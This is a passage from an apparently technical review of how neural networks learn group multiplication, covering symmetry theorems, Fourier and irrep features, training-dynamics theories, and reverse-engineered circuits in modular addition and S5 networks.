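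Together, the two requirements leave 124 of the 128 permitted subspaces, because only the trivial and sign irreps of S5 are unfaithful and faithfulness therefore removes just four. Looking for the smallest subspace narrows the choice to two. The faithful irreps occupy 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36 of the 120 dimensions, so the two candidates are the standard irrep and the irrep with the same matrices multiplied by the sign of the permutation. The preference for a small subspace doesn't follow from the symmetry or the task, so it has to come from training, as does any choice between these two.

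For addition modulo 6, minimality favours frequency 1 over frequencies 2 and 3 together. Modulo 113, there are 56 minimal candidates, each with two dimensions. The derivation permits the five-frequency solution that Nanda and colleagues found in their network, but that solution uses ten dimensions, and minimality would have predicted one with two.

### Does invariance force Fourier features into the weights?

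The projector theorem assumes a symmetric encoding. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the function the network computes is invariant, and derives the form of the weights from that. The network's input is a signal rather than a pair of group elements. A signal is a list of |G| complex numbers, one for each element of the group, and the group acts by shifting the list. For addition modulo 6, this means moving six numbers around a circle. The network is invariant if shifting any signal leaves its output unchanged.

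In a commutative group, each unit of the first layer has one complex weight per group element. The theorem then needs three conditions besides invariance:

- Shifting the input must have the same effect on the output as shifting the weights the opposite way.
- If two settings of the weights have the same norms and compute the same function, each unit's weights may differ only by an overall factor, a complex number of length 1. Marchetti and colleagues call this property "unitary symmetries".
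- No unit may have all its weights equal to zero.

The proof for addition modulo 6 starts by shifting the weights by one position. Because the network is invariant, the shift does not change the function it computes. The shift does not change the norms either. By the second condition, it must therefore multiply all of a unit's weights by the same number r of length 1. After six shifts the weights return to their original values, so r⁶ = 1. Each weight is therefore the previous one turned by a fixed multiple of 60 degrees, so the unit's weights have a single Fourier frequency.

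If the group is not commutative, each unit has a weight matrix for each group element, and a unitary matrix (the complex counterpart of a rotation or reflection) replaces r. The third condition becomes stricter, requiring the unit's outputs to be able to reach every matrix of that size. The weights then form an irrep, up to multiplication by a fixed matrix. If the weights are also orthogonal in a suitable sense, every irrep appears exactly once and the first layer computes the group's full Fourier transform.

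The theorem does not determine which frequency a unit uses. In one example, the paper gives weights of frequency 1 as the only solution for a single sigmoid unit that is invariant to the cyclic group, but the proof allows every frequency, including 0.

The theorem depends mostly on the condition on unitary symmetries, which ordinary networks can violate. Take a network with real weights that receives six numbers, replaces the negative ones with 0 (the ReLU activation) and adds up the results. Moving the six numbers around a circle doesn't change the total, so the network is invariant. But each hidden unit reads just one position, so its weights form a one-hot list, which contains all the frequencies. When the input shifts, the hidden units trade places, which doesn't affect the output because they all have the same output weight. The second condition rules this out because it doesn't allow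 units to trade places. Marchetti and colleagues extend the theorem to deeper networks only if the first layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and the later layers give the units different weights, at least near a zero input. They mention the restriction to complex weights as a limitation.

Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022), in *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks*, had already worked out what invariance implies for real ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Once redundant units are removed, the hidden weights consist of one or more vectors and their copies under the group's transformations, sometimes with the sign reversed. A vector with a separate copy for every group element can have almost any shape, so it need not look like a wave.

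In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that if a network of any depth is equivariant as a whole and its parameters are identifiable, then the group also acts on every hidden layer and each layer is equivariant with respect to these actions. Identifiable roughly means that two parameter settings can compute the same function only if they differ by a harmless rearrangement of the hidden layers. With the tanh activation, these rearrangements are reordering units and flipping their signs. The theorem does not determine how the group acts on the hidden layers or how training would produce these actions. Other researchers have proved identifiability for tanh, but it remains an open problem for deep ReLU networks.

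Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on photographs, with an extra loss that encouraged equivariance to left-right mirroring. In the tanh networks, many first-layer filters came in mirrored pairs, so mirroring the image swapped the two units' responses, sometimes with a change of sign. They then measured how well a linear rule could predict the first layer's response to a mirrored input. For networks trained to reproduce their input image, the relative error was 0.029 with tanh but 0.40 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lets pairs of units cancel out the nonlinearity. These results support a weaker conclusion than the Fourier theorem does, namely that a symmetric function tends to come with a symmetric arrangement of units, though the individual units don't need to have a single frequency.

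All these theorems also require symmetry for every possible input signal, but a network that groks addition modulo 113 receives only 12,769 pairs of one-hot lists. A large enough network could give the 113 numbers random embeddings and store the whole addition table in its later layers. It would then obey every symmetry of the table on those pairs without any Fourier structure in its embeddings.

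Marchetti and colleagues also trained networks and reconstructed the multiplication tables of three kinds of group from the weights, including addition modulo 6 and the permutations of three objects. Their loss rewarded invariance and orthogonal weights, and they chose an architecture with unitary symmetries. These results confirm that Fourier features can appear when the theorem's conditions hold approximately, but ordinary training on an operation table is not designed to meet any of these conditions.

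### Hwang and Park's closed helix

Hwang and Park plotted the embeddings of trained modular addition networks and found that the numbers lie roughly on a circle in each pair of leading directions. Together, the circles form a closed helix, a curve that winds around several circles at once and returns to its starting point. Their Proposition 7.1 is meant to explain this shape. In it, they conclude that if a one-dimensional compact commutative group M contains the numbers modulo p, then M is a circle and can be placed in a higher-dimensional space as a closed helix. "Compact" roughly means that M is bounded and has no missing end points. They infer that a network that has learned commutativity and associativity well enough will arrange its embeddings as a closed helix.

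To apply the proposition, the paper places the numbers on an interval from 0 to p and glues its ends together, which already makes a circle before any symmetry is used.

The proposition is also false as stated. Let M consist of 113 separate circles, labelled 0 to 112, and add two points by adding their angles and adding their labels modulo 113. M is a one-dimensional compact commutative group, and it contains the numbers modulo 113 as the points at angle 0. But M is not a circle, and each number lies on a different one of its circles. The proof excludes this case by assuming that M is connected, an assumption missing from the proposition. Even connectedness is not enough, because M could be a solenoid, a connected group that winds around endlessly without closing up into a circle, and some solenoids contain a copy of addition modulo 113. The conclusion does hold if M is both connected and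 a smooth curve.

Even the corrected version only determines what kind of group M is, and a group isomorphic to a circle can have any closed shape in the embedding space. The helix comes from a further choice in the proof, which represents each point by several rotations with whole-number frequencies. This choice presupposes that the embedding turns addition into multiplication, and that assumption gives the frequencies directly, without curves or compactness. Suppose that one coordinate of the embedding is a complex number φ(x) of length 1, and that φ(x + y) = φ(x)φ(y). Then φ(x) is φ(1) to the power x. Since adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, φ(1) to the power p must be 1, so φ is a Fourier frequency.

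But an explanation would have to establish that assumption. Hwang and Park measure whether the network's answers are commutative and associative, while the proposition requires a group operation in the embedding space. The network with random embeddings and a stored table gives perfectly commutative and associative answers without arranging its embeddings in a circle. Hwang and Park also leave out the identity and inverses that a group must have, because they consider these "simple and easy" for the network to learn.

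Two companion propositions take the same approach, and the second is more successful. For comparisons, Hwang and Park assume that the network places the items on a line, each to the right of the one before. This assumption already puts the items in order, so transitivity adds nothing. For the path of 64 points, they assume that the network places neighbouring points one unit apart on a line. This alone would allow the path to double back, with the first three points at 0, 1 and 0. The triangle equality rules that out because it requires the first and third points to be two units apart. The equality therefore determines the path's shape, although the line itself is still an assumption.

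## Predicting which permitted solution training reaches

For S5, symmetry and faithfulness leave 124 permitted subspaces. For addition modulo 113 there are more than 10^16, because any nonempty set of the 56 nonzero frequencies is faithful. The derivation doesn't show that gradient descent must end in one of these subspaces or that it favours one over another, so predicting the outcome requires a theory of training. Existing theories start from the random initial weights, the margin, the amount of data or the number of neurons. Most predict that a neuron learning group multiplication specialises in one irrep, but they differ on how many irreps the whole network ends up using.

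### Why each neuron settles on one irrep

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer that learns the multiplication table of any finite group. Each neuron (hidden unit) has three lists with one number per group element: u for the first input, v for the second and w for the answer. For inputs a and b, the neuron adds w(c) × (u(a) + v(b))² to the score of each possible answer c. Training starts from random lists, uses every entry of the table and keeps the sum of squares of each list fixed. At first it also keeps all the scores close to zero.

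For modular addition, we can see in four steps why a neuron drops all frequencies but one.

1. Squaring gives u(a)² + 2u(a)v(b) + v(b)². The term u(a)² ignores b, and for a fixed a the correct answer takes every value once as b varies. So this term doesn't favour correct answers on average, and neither does v(b)². Only the product u(a)v(b) helps.
2. Each list is a sum of waves, one per frequency. Averaged over the whole table, a frequency in u contributes only in combination with the same frequency in v and w.
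3. That contribution is the product of the three amplitudes (the sizes of the waves) and the cosine of a phase mismatch. The mismatch is zero when the phase of w, its position in the cycle, equals the phases of u and v added together. Training increases the sum of all these contributions, which He and colleagues call the energy.
4. Suppose the phases match and each list divides its fixed length equally between two frequencies. Every amplitude is then smaller by a factor of √2, so each product of three falls to 1/(2√2). The two products add up to only 71% of what a single frequency would give.

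For a noncommutative group, a d × d matrix replaces the amplitude and phase. The theorem states that from almost every random start, each neuron keeps only one nontrivial irrep, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. The neuron's three matrices for this irrep all have rank one, meaning that each is a column of d numbers times a row of d numbers. Energy also explains the low rank. In the standard irrep of S5, a matrix spread evenly over all four dimensions gives at most half the energy of a rank-one matrix of the same size. The matrices also align across layers, so that the one for w is proportional to the product of the other two, which for modular addition is the rule that the phases add up.

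Each neuron supplies only one direction in an irrep's subspace, so the neurons must achieve completeness together. The standard irrep's subspace has 16 dimensions and therefore needs at least 16 neurons.

The theorem applies to a simplified loss that is accurate while the scores are small. He and colleagues bound the error of this simplification over any fixed stretch of training, but the neurons reach their final state only in the limit of infinite time. They also have not proved that the neurons jointly give the right answers for noncommutative groups, although a network trained on one such group, with 21 elements, reached perfect accuracy.

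The main limitation for grokking is that training uses the whole table. With no pairs held out, the theorem covers the features a network learns but not generalisation. He et al. leave training on part of the table as an open problem.

### How frequencies compete and neurons vote

In the simplified loss, the neurons do not affect one another, so each neuron's irrep depends only on its own starting weights. For commutative groups, He and colleagues prove that a neuron ends up with the irrep that had the largest starting amplitude, provided that the phases start out matched and the amplitudes are the same in the input and output lists. Each frequency's relative growth rate is proportional to its amplitude, minus a term that is the same for all frequencies. A frequency that starts with a 10% larger amplitude than the others therefore grows faster, and its lead widens.

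In practice, starting phases are random. An earlier paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that the winning frequency needs both a large starting amplitude and a small phase mismatch, which it calls a lottery ticket mechanism. Every nonzero frequency has the same chance of winning, so a wide network should contain all of them. The paper's 512-neuron network, trained on the full table for addition modulo 23, used all 11. For addition modulo 113, if each of 512 neurons independently had an equal chance of ending up with any of the 56 frequencies, the network would contain all of them more than 99% of the time.

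A single neuron doesn't reliably indicate the answer, because its errors depend on its phase. If many neurons share a frequency and have evenly spread phases, these errors cancel. Adding up all the frequencies then cancels the scores of almost all wrong answers, leaving 2 units for a + b and 1 unit each for 2a and 2b. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the correct answer 37 gets 2 units, while 87 (twice 100, modulo 113) and 100 (twice 50) get 1 each. The correct answer always has the highest score, so further training only has to enlarge the scores.

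He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator" and prove it for commutative groups with an odd number of elements. The two false peaks appear because both inputs share one embedding. The same averaging removes the peaks when the inputs have separate embeddings whose phases vary independently.

### All the irreps or only a few?

An earlier paper, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023), derives similar features from the idea that training favours large margins. It also uses squared activations and the full table. The margin is the smallest gap, across all table entries, between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, for a fixed overall size of the weights. With very weak regularisation, the weights that minimise the loss approach the largest possible margin. This result describes the best solution but does not prove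 that gradient descent finds it.

"Feature emergence via margin maximization" proves that, for addition modulo a prime p, every maximum-margin network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons has one frequency per neuron and uses every nonzero frequency. A simplified calculation for p = 113 shows why the network uses every frequency. Suppose it scores each answer with a weighted average of cosines, one per frequency, which all equal 1 at the correct answer. Over the 112 wrong answers, each cosine adds up to −1, so the average wrong score is −1/112 whatever the weighting. The margin, which is the correct score minus the highest wrong score, is therefore largest when all the wrong answers tie. This happens only if all 56 frequencies have equal weight, and the margin is then about 1.009. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 0.9985, so the margin is about 0.0015.

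Margin theory predicts that a maximum-margin network for modular addition uses every frequency. For other groups, it predicts that the network uses every nontrivial irrep if the group's characters meet a certain condition. S5 meets the condition, so a maximum-margin network with at least 1,190 neurons uses all six nontrivial irreps. For groups that don't meet it, reaching the maximum margin may require only some of the irreps. When Morwani and colleagues trained a network on S5, its margin approached the predicted maximum, each neuron came to use one irrep, and higher-dimensional irreps had more neurons.

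Other networks use far fewer. Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses five of the 56 frequencies. In Jeong and colleagues' S5 networks, a median of 90.5% of the embeddings' squared norm ended up in the 16 dimensions of a single irrep, although in eight of the twenty runs the share was only 33% to 57%. These S5 networks had 128 neurons, ReLU activations and ordinary weight decay, and trained on 40% of the table, so they meet none of the theorem's main conditions.

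Weight decay may have the largest effect on which permitted solution training reaches. Morwani and colleagues measure the size of the weights by summing the cubes of the neurons' norms. Doubling all the weights of a squared-activation neuron multiplies its output by eight, so one neuron can produce the same total output as eight neurons half its size, and this measure is the same for both. Ordinary weight decay sums the squares instead, so its penalty is half as large for the single neuron. It therefore favours a few strong neurons, which could also reduce the number of frequencies. The theorem does not cover ordinary weight decay, but He and colleagues describe a similar effect in modular addition with held-out pairs, where weight decay removes leftover frequencies after the network has memorised its examples.

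### The order of learning and the amount of data

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study networks that multiply a sequence of group elements and start with weights close to zero. The neurons slowly turn towards the irrep that would reduce the loss most. Some of them then grow abruptly, the loss drops, and the process repeats with the remaining error. The irrep that comes next is the one with the highest value of

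s^(k+1) / (C × d)^((k−1)/2)

where k is the number of inputs, s is the irrep's strength in the encoding of the inputs, d is its dimension, and C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise.

With one-hot inputs, s is 1 for every irrep, so irreps of lower dimension come first. The effect is weak for two inputs. In S5, a four-dimensional irrep scores 1.22 times as high as the six-dimensional one when k = 2, but 2.25 times as high when k = 5. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier experiments with two inputs had trouble detecting the order. For modular addition with a prime modulus and one-hot inputs, all the nonzero frequencies tie. The theorem assumes no ties, so it predicts an order of frequencies only for encodings in which some frequencies are stronger than others.

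In He and colleagues' experiments on permutations of four objects, by contrast, higher-dimensional irreps ended up with more neurons. A random list spreads its squared norm evenly over the input dimensions, so an irrep that occupies d² of them starts with a share proportional to d². The larger starting share of high-dimensional irreps outweighed the higher energy that low-dimensional irreps can reach. The two results are compatible because an irrep can appear early and still end up with few neurons.

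Neither theory includes held-out pairs, but *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) does. In this account, the output layer first fits the training examples using the hidden layer's random features. The error signal then starts to carry information about the answers, and each neuron climbs an energy function whose local maxima are single irreps. If the training pairs are a random sample of the table, the maxima for irreps of dimension d survive with high probability once the number of pairs is of order d² × |G| × log |G|. The constant is unknown, so the result does not determine whether 40% of a particular table is enough, but it allows comparisons between irreps.

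| Irrep of S5 | Average share of a random list's squared norm | Order score, two one-hot inputs | Training pairs needed, relative to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Each four-dimensional irrep | 13.3% | 0.50 | 16 |
| Each five-dimensional irrep | 20.8% | 0.45 | 25 |
| Six-dimensional irrep | 30.0% | 0.41 | 36 |

Networks trained on part of the table may favour a small faithful irrep because the larger ones need more data, as listed in the last column. This explanation is tentative because the theorem gives a sufficient number of pairs, and a maximum might survive with fewer.

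Tian's experiments on modular addition support the predicted scaling. As the modulus p grew, the fraction of the table needed for generalisation fell roughly in proportion to (log p)/p. But even when a maximum survives, training may not reach it. With 20% of the table for addition modulo 127, training found Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but a solution that did not generalise at 0.005, even though the task and its symmetries were the same.

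Tian also proves that once the hidden layer has learned some irreps, the error signal pushes neurons towards the missing ones. This again predicts that a wide enough network will learn them all. Tian and Marchetti et al. both use a squared-error loss, which is zero only when the network reproduces the encoding of the answer exactly. A one-hot answer contains every irrep, so the loss stays positive if the network leaves one out. But a network can classify correctly with just one faithful irrep, because it only has to give the right answer the highest score.

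### Operations other than multiplication

One irrep per neuron is not a general rule for tasks built from groups. In *Learning Words in Groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) study operations such as aba⁻¹ and a²b. They represent each operation as a three-dimensional array with a 1 at position (a, b, c) if c is the correct answer and a 0 otherwise. The rank of this array is the smallest number of products u(a)v(b)w(c) that add up to it. If each hidden unit multiplies a number from one input by a number from the other, the rank is also the number of units needed to reproduce the array exactly. Storing each table entry separately would take |G|² units, or 14,400 for S5, but the rank is often much lower.

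For ordinary multiplication, the low-rank solutions use the same irrep for both inputs and the answer, as in the theories above. Within an irrep of dimension d, the network has to multiply two d × d matrices. The schoolbook method takes d³ multiplications, which is eight for 2 × 2 matrices, but Strassen's algorithm needs only seven. Shutman and colleagues found that trained networks make similar savings, often matching the best rank bounds the researchers could check.

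An irrep represents aba⁻¹ as the matrix for a, times the matrix for b, times the inverse of the matrix for a. The input b and the answer use that irrep directly, but a enters through products of two matrix entries. In the standard irrep of S5, these products decompose into the trivial irrep, the standard irrep, a five-dimensional one and the six-dimensional one. A neuron can therefore combine one irrep for a with another for b. Shutman and colleagues found such combinations in trained networks, mainly in a simplified model trained on full tables, and report similar behaviour in ordinary networks and with held-out pairs. Someone who expects a, b and the answer to use the same irrep could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the group.

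### Breaking the tie in S5

The two smallest candidates for S5, the standard irrep and its sign-multiplied version, have the same values in every column of the table above. The energy in He and colleagues' theorem is also the same for both. So each neuron should be equally likely to learn either one, and a wide network should contain both.

By contrast, in all twenty of Jeong and colleagues' runs, the network learned the standard irrep, regardless of which candidate had the larger starting alignment (the share of the embeddings' squared norm in that candidate's subspace). But the naturally occurring differences in starting alignment were tiny. The two embedding matrices contain 61,440 numbers, and if these start out independent and normally distributed, the alignment typically deviates from its average of 0.133 by about 0.002.

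To test larger differences, Jeong and colleagues rotated the starting embeddings towards the other candidate. When that candidate's starting alignment was 0.18, all five runs switched to it. At 0.165, four of five switched, but at 0.15 only three of ten did. The starting weights can therefore override the default, as the lottery account suggests, but only when they give the other candidate a lead far larger than chance produces.

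No one has yet explained why the networks default to the standard irrep rather than its product with the sign. The default is more puzzling because the product gives a larger margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one. With the character of the standard irrep as the score, the correct answer gets 4 and the best wrong answer, one swap away, gets 2. Multiplying by the sign turns that 2 into −2, and the best wrong answer then gets only 1. All twenty runs used the same training split, which could have influenced the choice. But other researchers had also found the standard irrep when they reverse engineered S5 networks, so a peculiarity of this split is unlikely to be the whole reason.

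## Checking the prediction inside a trained network

Theories of training predict that each neuron in a network that has learned a group's multiplication specialises in one irrep. High test accuracy can't confirm this, because a network that stores the multiplication table and one that computes with rotations can give identical answers. We have to examine the trained network's weights to find out whether they consist of irreps, which irreps the network uses, and how the later layers turn them into an answer.

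### Finding the frequencies in an embedding

For addition, the standard tool is the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into frequencies. Suppose one row of an embedding matrix for addition modulo 6 is (6, 2, −1, −6, −2, 1). To measure frequency 3, we multiply the row entry by entry with that frequency's wave, (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), and add up the results, which gives 6. Dividing by the wave's squared norm, also 6, gives an amplitude of 1. Subtracting the frequency-3 part, (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), from the row leaves (5, 3, −2, −5, −3, 2). The same procedure with the cosine and sine of frequency 1 accounts for all of this remainder. The frequency-3 part has a squared norm of 6 and the frequency-1 part has a squared norm of 76, so they make up 7% and 93% of the row's squared norm.

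Every list splits into frequencies in this way, so the evidence is how few frequencies hold most of the norm, not that frequencies are present. Modulo 113, any five nonzero frequencies occupy ten of the 113 dimensions, so they hold about 9% of an untrained embedding on average.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to their trained network and found only six frequencies with a noticeable norm in the embedding. The later layers used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

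### From two rotations to a sum

Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network adds angles using the school rules for the cosine and sine of a sum. At frequency 14, the number 100 corresponds to a turn of 140.2° and the number 50 to a turn of 70.1°, once full turns are removed. The rules give:

- cosine of the sum: (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864
- sine of the sum: (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

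These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, the turn for the correct answer, 37. The output layer then scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between its turn and this one, and adds up the scores from all the frequencies.

| Candidate for 100 + 50 | Score from frequency 14 | Score from all five, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 29 and 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 21 and 53 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

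With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer, 37, ranks first by only 0.002. With all five frequencies, its lead over the highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, grows to 2.41.

Several measurements support this account. The weights from the neurons to the outputs consist almost entirely of the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the norm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activity. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variation in the outputs.

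A good fit could still miss the part that matters for the answers, so Nanda and colleagues also tried ablation, which means deleting a component and running the network again. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. (They later turned these deletions into measures of progress during training.)

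The ablations show that the network depends on these frequencies. They are less informative about how it carries out the middle step, in which neurons that can only add their inputs and cut off negative values have to produce products of cosines. Most of the later disagreements are about this step.

### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai and colleagues generalised the account to every finite group, also in 2023. In their version, the network looks up an irrep's matrices for a and b, multiplies them to get the matrix for ab, and scores each candidate c by the trace of the matrix for abc⁻¹. For addition, this trace is twice the cosine score above.

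The main S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used the standard and sign irreps, which accounted for 93% and 7% of the embeddings. Of its 128 neurons, 119 carried only the standard irrep, 7 carried only the sign irrep, and 2 were never active. The characters of these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. When they deleted the entries of the standard matrix for ab from the neurons' activity, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing uniformly.

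But those entries accounted for only 11% of the variation in the standard neurons, while 77% depended on a alone or b alone. Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how the neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same architecture on the same task and came to a different conclusion. It found that most neurons respond to each input with only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponds to one coset of a subgroup.

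One example is a neuron that tests whether ab moves object 1 to place 5, where ab means "first b, then a". It needs only the place where b puts object 1 and the place whose contents a moves to place 5. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and takes the difference between the values of these two. If the difference is zero, the places are the same and ab moves object 1 to place 5. If the difference is positive, the neuron becomes active and lowers the score of every candidate that makes this move. The neuron is silent when the difference is negative as well as when it is zero, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed to detect negative differences. The 25 combinations of object and place together identify every permutation.

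Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of permutations of five and six objects. Over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most barely varied within those cosets. Removing the neurons without this property left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

They also explained why the outputs resemble characters. The standard character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. A network can therefore produce this character, plus one, by counting the objects that c and ab send to the same place, without multiplying matrices. So we can't tell from the 84.8% fit which of the two accounts is right.

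Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the networks in ways that should damage a coset circuit or leave it intact, and the results matched their expectations. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are {0} and itself, so the networks could not have been using cosets in Stander and colleagues' sense.

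| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. These tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supports it only weakly, because networks that use a different algorithm also pass them.

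### Vectors that the irrep permutes

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier papers had missed. Within a neuron's irrep, the weights come from a small set of vectors that the irrep's matrices permute. For S4, the group of permutations of four objects, one such set is the four corners of a tetrahedron, because every matrix of the irrep maps the tetrahedron onto itself. For the standard irrep of S5, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

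Chughtai and colleagues had found that a single neuron's weights lie in one irrep, and Stander and colleagues that they are constant on the cosets of a subgroup. Wu and colleagues reconcile these observations by proving that any list of weights with both properties must come from such a set of vectors.

It also shows how the neurons work together. A full circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, which makes 25 for the standard irrep. We can rewrite Wu and colleagues' formula for this circuit in elementary terms:

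1. Give each of the five places a fixed label, for example −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.
2. Take a candidate answer c. If c were correct, b would have to move each object to the place from which a carries it to its position in c.
3. For each object, subtract the label of the place where b actually moves it from the label of the place where b would have to move it. Replace negative results with 0, as ReLU does.
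4. Add up the five results and subtract the total from a constant.

The correct answer puts every object where it should be, so nothing is subtracted from its score. Any wrong answer puts at least one object on a place whose label is too low. With these labels, the constant is 4, so the correct answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 3. The network does not need the complete matrix product.

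The scores also have the two-sided symmetry. If we replace (a, b) with (ga, bh), the candidate gch gets exactly the score that c had. This is stronger than answering correctly, because it covers the scores of all 120 candidates. Wu and colleagues found that trained networks approximately have this symmetry, although the architecture doesn't enforce it.

In this circuit, the embedding lists for each input span only four of the standard irrep's 16 dimensions. They are the lists from the earlier example of an incomplete irrep. Because they respect only one side of the symmetry, they fall outside the family that the projector theorem permits. A network can therefore have symmetric scores without having the embeddings that the theorem describes.

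This also weakens the case for completeness. With this incomplete encoding, using ReLU as above instead of plain matrix multiplication widens the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the best wrong one from 10% of the correct score to 25%. The stalling that Jeong and colleagues saw with incomplete irreps may depend on which part of the irrep they kept, since the circuit needs matching parts for the two inputs. Their alignment measure doesn't settle this, because an embedding can have 100% alignment while filling only four of the 16 dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues, by contrast, report a rank of 17 for their main network's embeddings, which is the combined size of both complete subspaces.

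The size of the vector sets may also explain why S5 networks tend to learn the standard irrep rather than its product with the sign, a question the theories of training don't answer.

| Irrep of S5 | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons in one full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 2 (a simpler circuit) |
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| One five-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 10 | 100 |
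| The other five-dimensional irrep | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

According to Wu and colleagues, this order matches how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned each irrep over 50 random starts. The two ends of the table fit well, because the sign and standard irreps were the most common and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. The middle fits less well, because Chughtai and colleagues describe the other three as about equally common, and one of them would need 144 neurons in a network that had only 128. The networks that learned that irrep must have used an incomplete circuit or a different one. If networks learn some irreps more often because those irreps need fewer neurons, the difference should shrink in wider networks.

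### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of an explanation, which is to use it to prove that the network is accurate. One can always find the exact accuracy by running all 14,400 input pairs. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. Theirs has four steps:

1. Label each neuron with its irrep and its pair of vectors, and build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
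2. Find the idealised network's margin. The two-sided symmetry makes it the same for every input pair, so one run is enough.
3. For each input pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true, but the idealised network is a poor match, which increases the limit in step 3 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

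They trained 100 networks on S5, all with the same training set. Running every input pair took 2.20 seconds per network and showed 100% accuracy. The proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and close to zero for about half.

Many of the failures had a visible cause. In some networks, the place labels differed between neurons, which invalidates the symmetry argument. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. The 55% of networks with neither problem had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The explanation fitted far fewer networks on A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, where 78% had one problem or the other.

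A similar proof based only on cosets gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. Stander and colleagues' observations still held in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined. The guarantee was low because the coset account leaves many of the weights unspecified, so the proof has to allow for their worst possible values. A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence that an explanation is nearly complete, but a low one may only mean that the explanation was too vague or the proof's bound too loose.

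### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on modular addition can use the same frequencies but combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each input gets. The other gave both inputs a fixed, equal weight. Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles.

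In the "clock" procedure, which Nanda and colleagues described, the network adds the angles of a and b. In the "pizza" procedure, it instead takes the midpoint between a and b, which usually lies inside the circle. For a given sum, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the slice the midpoint is in. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily, but no multiplication.

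The pizza algorithm is weak when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. At each frequency, its score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(θ/2)|, where θ is the angle between a and b. For example, 100 + 50 and 77 + 73 both equal 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, a clock gives this answer a score of 1 for both pairs, but a pizza gives it 0.82 for 100 + 50 and only 0.01 for 77 + 73. At frequency 35, the pizza's score for 77 + 73 is 0.73, so a pizza network can compensate for low scores at one frequency by using several.

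Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and compared its outputs with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. Using its three main circles, this network reached 91.4% accuracy, while the network with ordinary attention reached 100% using three circles. They also varied the strength of attention continuously and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock, which came at a higher strength in wider networks.

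The task's symmetry doesn't determine which of the two procedures a network learns, because both give the right answers. But only the clock scores share that symmetry. Replacing (a, b) with (a + k, b − k) leaves every clock score unchanged, and it changes the pizza scores without changing the pizza network's answers.

### One algorithm after all?

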